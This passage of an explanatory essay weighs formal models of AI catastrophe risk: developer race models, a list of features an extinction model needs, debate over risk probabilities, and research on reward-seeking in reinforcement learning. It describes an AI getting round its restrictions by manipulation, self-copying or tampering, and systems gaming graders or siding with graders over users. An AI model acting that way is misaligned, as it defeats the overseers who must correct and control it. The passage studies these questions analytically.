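If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between the two thresholds, developers would all gain if everyone were careful, but they will be careless, so regulation helps. Above 78 per cent, they are careful without regulation. Below 33 per cent, the model implies that regulation does harm, because developers gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks.

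That last conclusion should not be applied to extinction. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds when a setback also hurt rival developers, but the loss is still limited to what the developers would have gained. If each setback also caused outsiders a loss of nine times the value of the prize, the 33 per cent threshold would fall to 3.3 per cent. The results also depend on the distance to the finish, because in a long race the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and careful developers often do well without regulation. Under some conditions, the model even implies that governments should encourage risk-taking.

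A government would therefore have to know p, s and the length of the race before it could draw any policy advice from this model. Experts disagree widely about the length of the race, and nobody has measured p. A commentator who already favours or opposes regulation can choose values that support that view.

### What an informative model of extinction would need

A more realistic model might leave less room for this, but it would also be harder to analyse. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, if pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. We should not test it directly, and even indirect tests may require building powerful AI, so they ask what a useful formal model of it must include.

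They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because she has pointed it at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can help settle this argument even if it is wrong about many other things, but it has to include the Moon's motion.

The argument about AI is that people cannot specify exactly what they value, that a powerful system with the wrong goal would take apart its surroundings for resources, that humans depend on those surroundings, and that the system could get round any restrictions. A model that can evaluate this argument needs the following features:

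- "Humans" and "harm" must be made up of simpler things in the model. If the AI merely chooses between buttons labelled "help" and "harm", the modeller has assumed away the difficulty of specifying values.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one realistic way round its restrictions, such as manipulating other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or using something its designers did not know about.

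The modeller must also have tried to represent reality with reasonable accuracy. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to find the AI's best strategy and show that it is optimal. They can do this in simple decision problems and some kinds of poker, but not in a simulation of the real world. Each feature on the list makes the model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suggest that the process leading to extinction might be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

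Kovarik and colleagues have not proved this. Their list consists of necessary conditions, and their claim about complexity is a judgement that a clever simplification could overturn. Physicists, for example, can predict a gas's pressure without tracking every molecule. Kovarik and colleagues also accept that a model too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments. Even so, their list explains why the race models cannot settle whether AI could cause extinction. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is a payoff of 0. Like the fables discussed earlier, the model may clarify an idea about competition without showing how likely disaster is.

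Ord and colleagues' formula leads to a similar dilemma. Leaving out important features makes a model less likely to be adequate, but including them gives the modeller more opportunities to make a mistake. If each of 30 steps has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 26 per cent.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Suppose a reader would put the risk of disaster from AI at 2 per cent without any model, then learns that the two-team race model gives 67 per cent. If she gives that model one chance in ten of being adequate, the formula raises her estimate to about 8.5 per cent. If she gives it one chance in a hundred, her estimate rises to only about 2.7 per cent. Neither the original 2 per cent nor the weight she gives the model comes from the mathematics.

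The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can calculate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. In their view, forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a suitable set of past cases nor an adequate theory, so their probabilities are personal judgements that look more precise than they are. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among people with a strong record of forecasting other events.

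A good record on ordinary questions does not settle which group to believe, because forecasting scores hardly penalise errors about very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 1 per cent chance when the true chance is 0.01 per cent, and none of them happens. Her estimates are 100 times too high, but her score is almost perfect. Under a common scoring rule that squares the errors, her average penalty is 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered "50 per cent" every time.

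A critic can reply that a government which ignores the probabilities still acts as if it had one. Imagine a precaution that costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. By simple expected cost, it is worthwhile if

0.1 × p × $100 trillion > $1 billion,

or if p is above one in 10,000. A government that accepts the other figures and refuses to pay is behaving as though the risk were lower than that.

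The reply is right that doing nothing is also a choice, but we can't work out the government's estimate of p from its refusal, because it may doubt that the precaution would cut the risk by a tenth. Similarly, we can't work out a Challenger's estimate of resistance from the fact that it did not attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. Better computer security, for example, also prevents ordinary crime. A government can justify such policies without estimating the risk, but if it is considering burdensome restrictions on AI development, it must still decide whether the danger justifies them. Rejecting the restrictions also means acting on an uncertain judgment about the danger.

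Even unreliable estimates can help if they support the same decision. Both medians from the tournament are far above the threshold of one in 10,000, so a government that believed either would pay the $1 billion. If the precaution cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1 per cent, and the two estimates would lead to opposite decisions. The government would then need to know whether the risk was above 1 per cent, which the tournament could not settle. Both estimates might also be far too high or far too low, which would make their agreement misleading.

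### A prediction about how AI systems learn

Theorists can make more progress on claims about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. In December 2026 Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper's mathematical framework describes which pressures make a trait spread during reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an AI system by making rewarded behaviour more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, will favour strategies that work in many situations. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the system reasons about what will earn a reward and acts accordingly.

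The blog post *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen in a simpler model. A system can succeed on each training task through a skill suited to that task or by working out what the grader rewards. Suppose practice on one task improves reward-seeking on every other task by half as much as on the practiced one, but improves the local skills needed there by only a twentieth as much. Neither has an advantage when there is only one task. With 21 tasks and one unit of practice on each, reward-seeking improves by 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11 units on every task and local skill by 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2. If total practice stays fixed as tasks are added, both figures shrink, but reward-seeking still improves 5.5 times as much.

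This conclusion depends on reward-seeking either transferring more easily than local skills or being more effective from the start. The post calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic, including that practising a local skill doesn't help a reward-seeking system at all. It also proposes experiments in which researchers give small language models a known advantage from reward-seeking, train them on different numbers of tasks and see whether the results match the equations. These researchers can repeat the process with one condition changed, which a theorist of the nuclear peace cannot do.

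The paper proposing the framework reports checks in several training set-ups. These support its account of what makes traits spread, but the prediction about varied training needs its own test. A theorist could also protect that prediction after a failed test. In earlier work, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of one AI system that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and found that versions with more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce this with the open model Olmo 3 that found no such effect. Someone might say that Olmo's training was not varied enough. That could be true, but unless the theorist has said beforehand how much variety is enough, that threshold is as easy to adjust as D in the voting model.

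If the prediction succeeds in careful experiments, researchers will have learned something important about training and will have more reason to trust the framework's other predictions about it. But Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, warns against confusing reward-seeking with reward-hacking, which means earning rewards in ways the designers did not intend. A reward-seeking system might behave as intended for the wrong reason. For example, it might notice that it could cheat on a programming test, but solve the problem honestly because it expects that a grader would probably catch the cheating.

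For reward-seeking to cause a catastrophe, the system would also have to behave badly when it expected to get away with it, and people would have to fail to stop it in time. Suppose the probability that a system seeks reward is 0.5, the probability that it then behaves badly is 0.2, and the probability that people then fail to stop it is 0.1. The chance of catastrophe by this route is 1 per cent. If experiments raise the first probability to 0.95, the chance rises to 1.9 per cent, and certainty that the system seeks reward would raise it only to 2 per cent. To learn whether the risk is much higher or lower than that, researchers would need evidence about the other two steps. They can study bad behaviour in systems too weak to do much damage, but the last step depends on what people could do against a system more capable than any they have yet had to stop.
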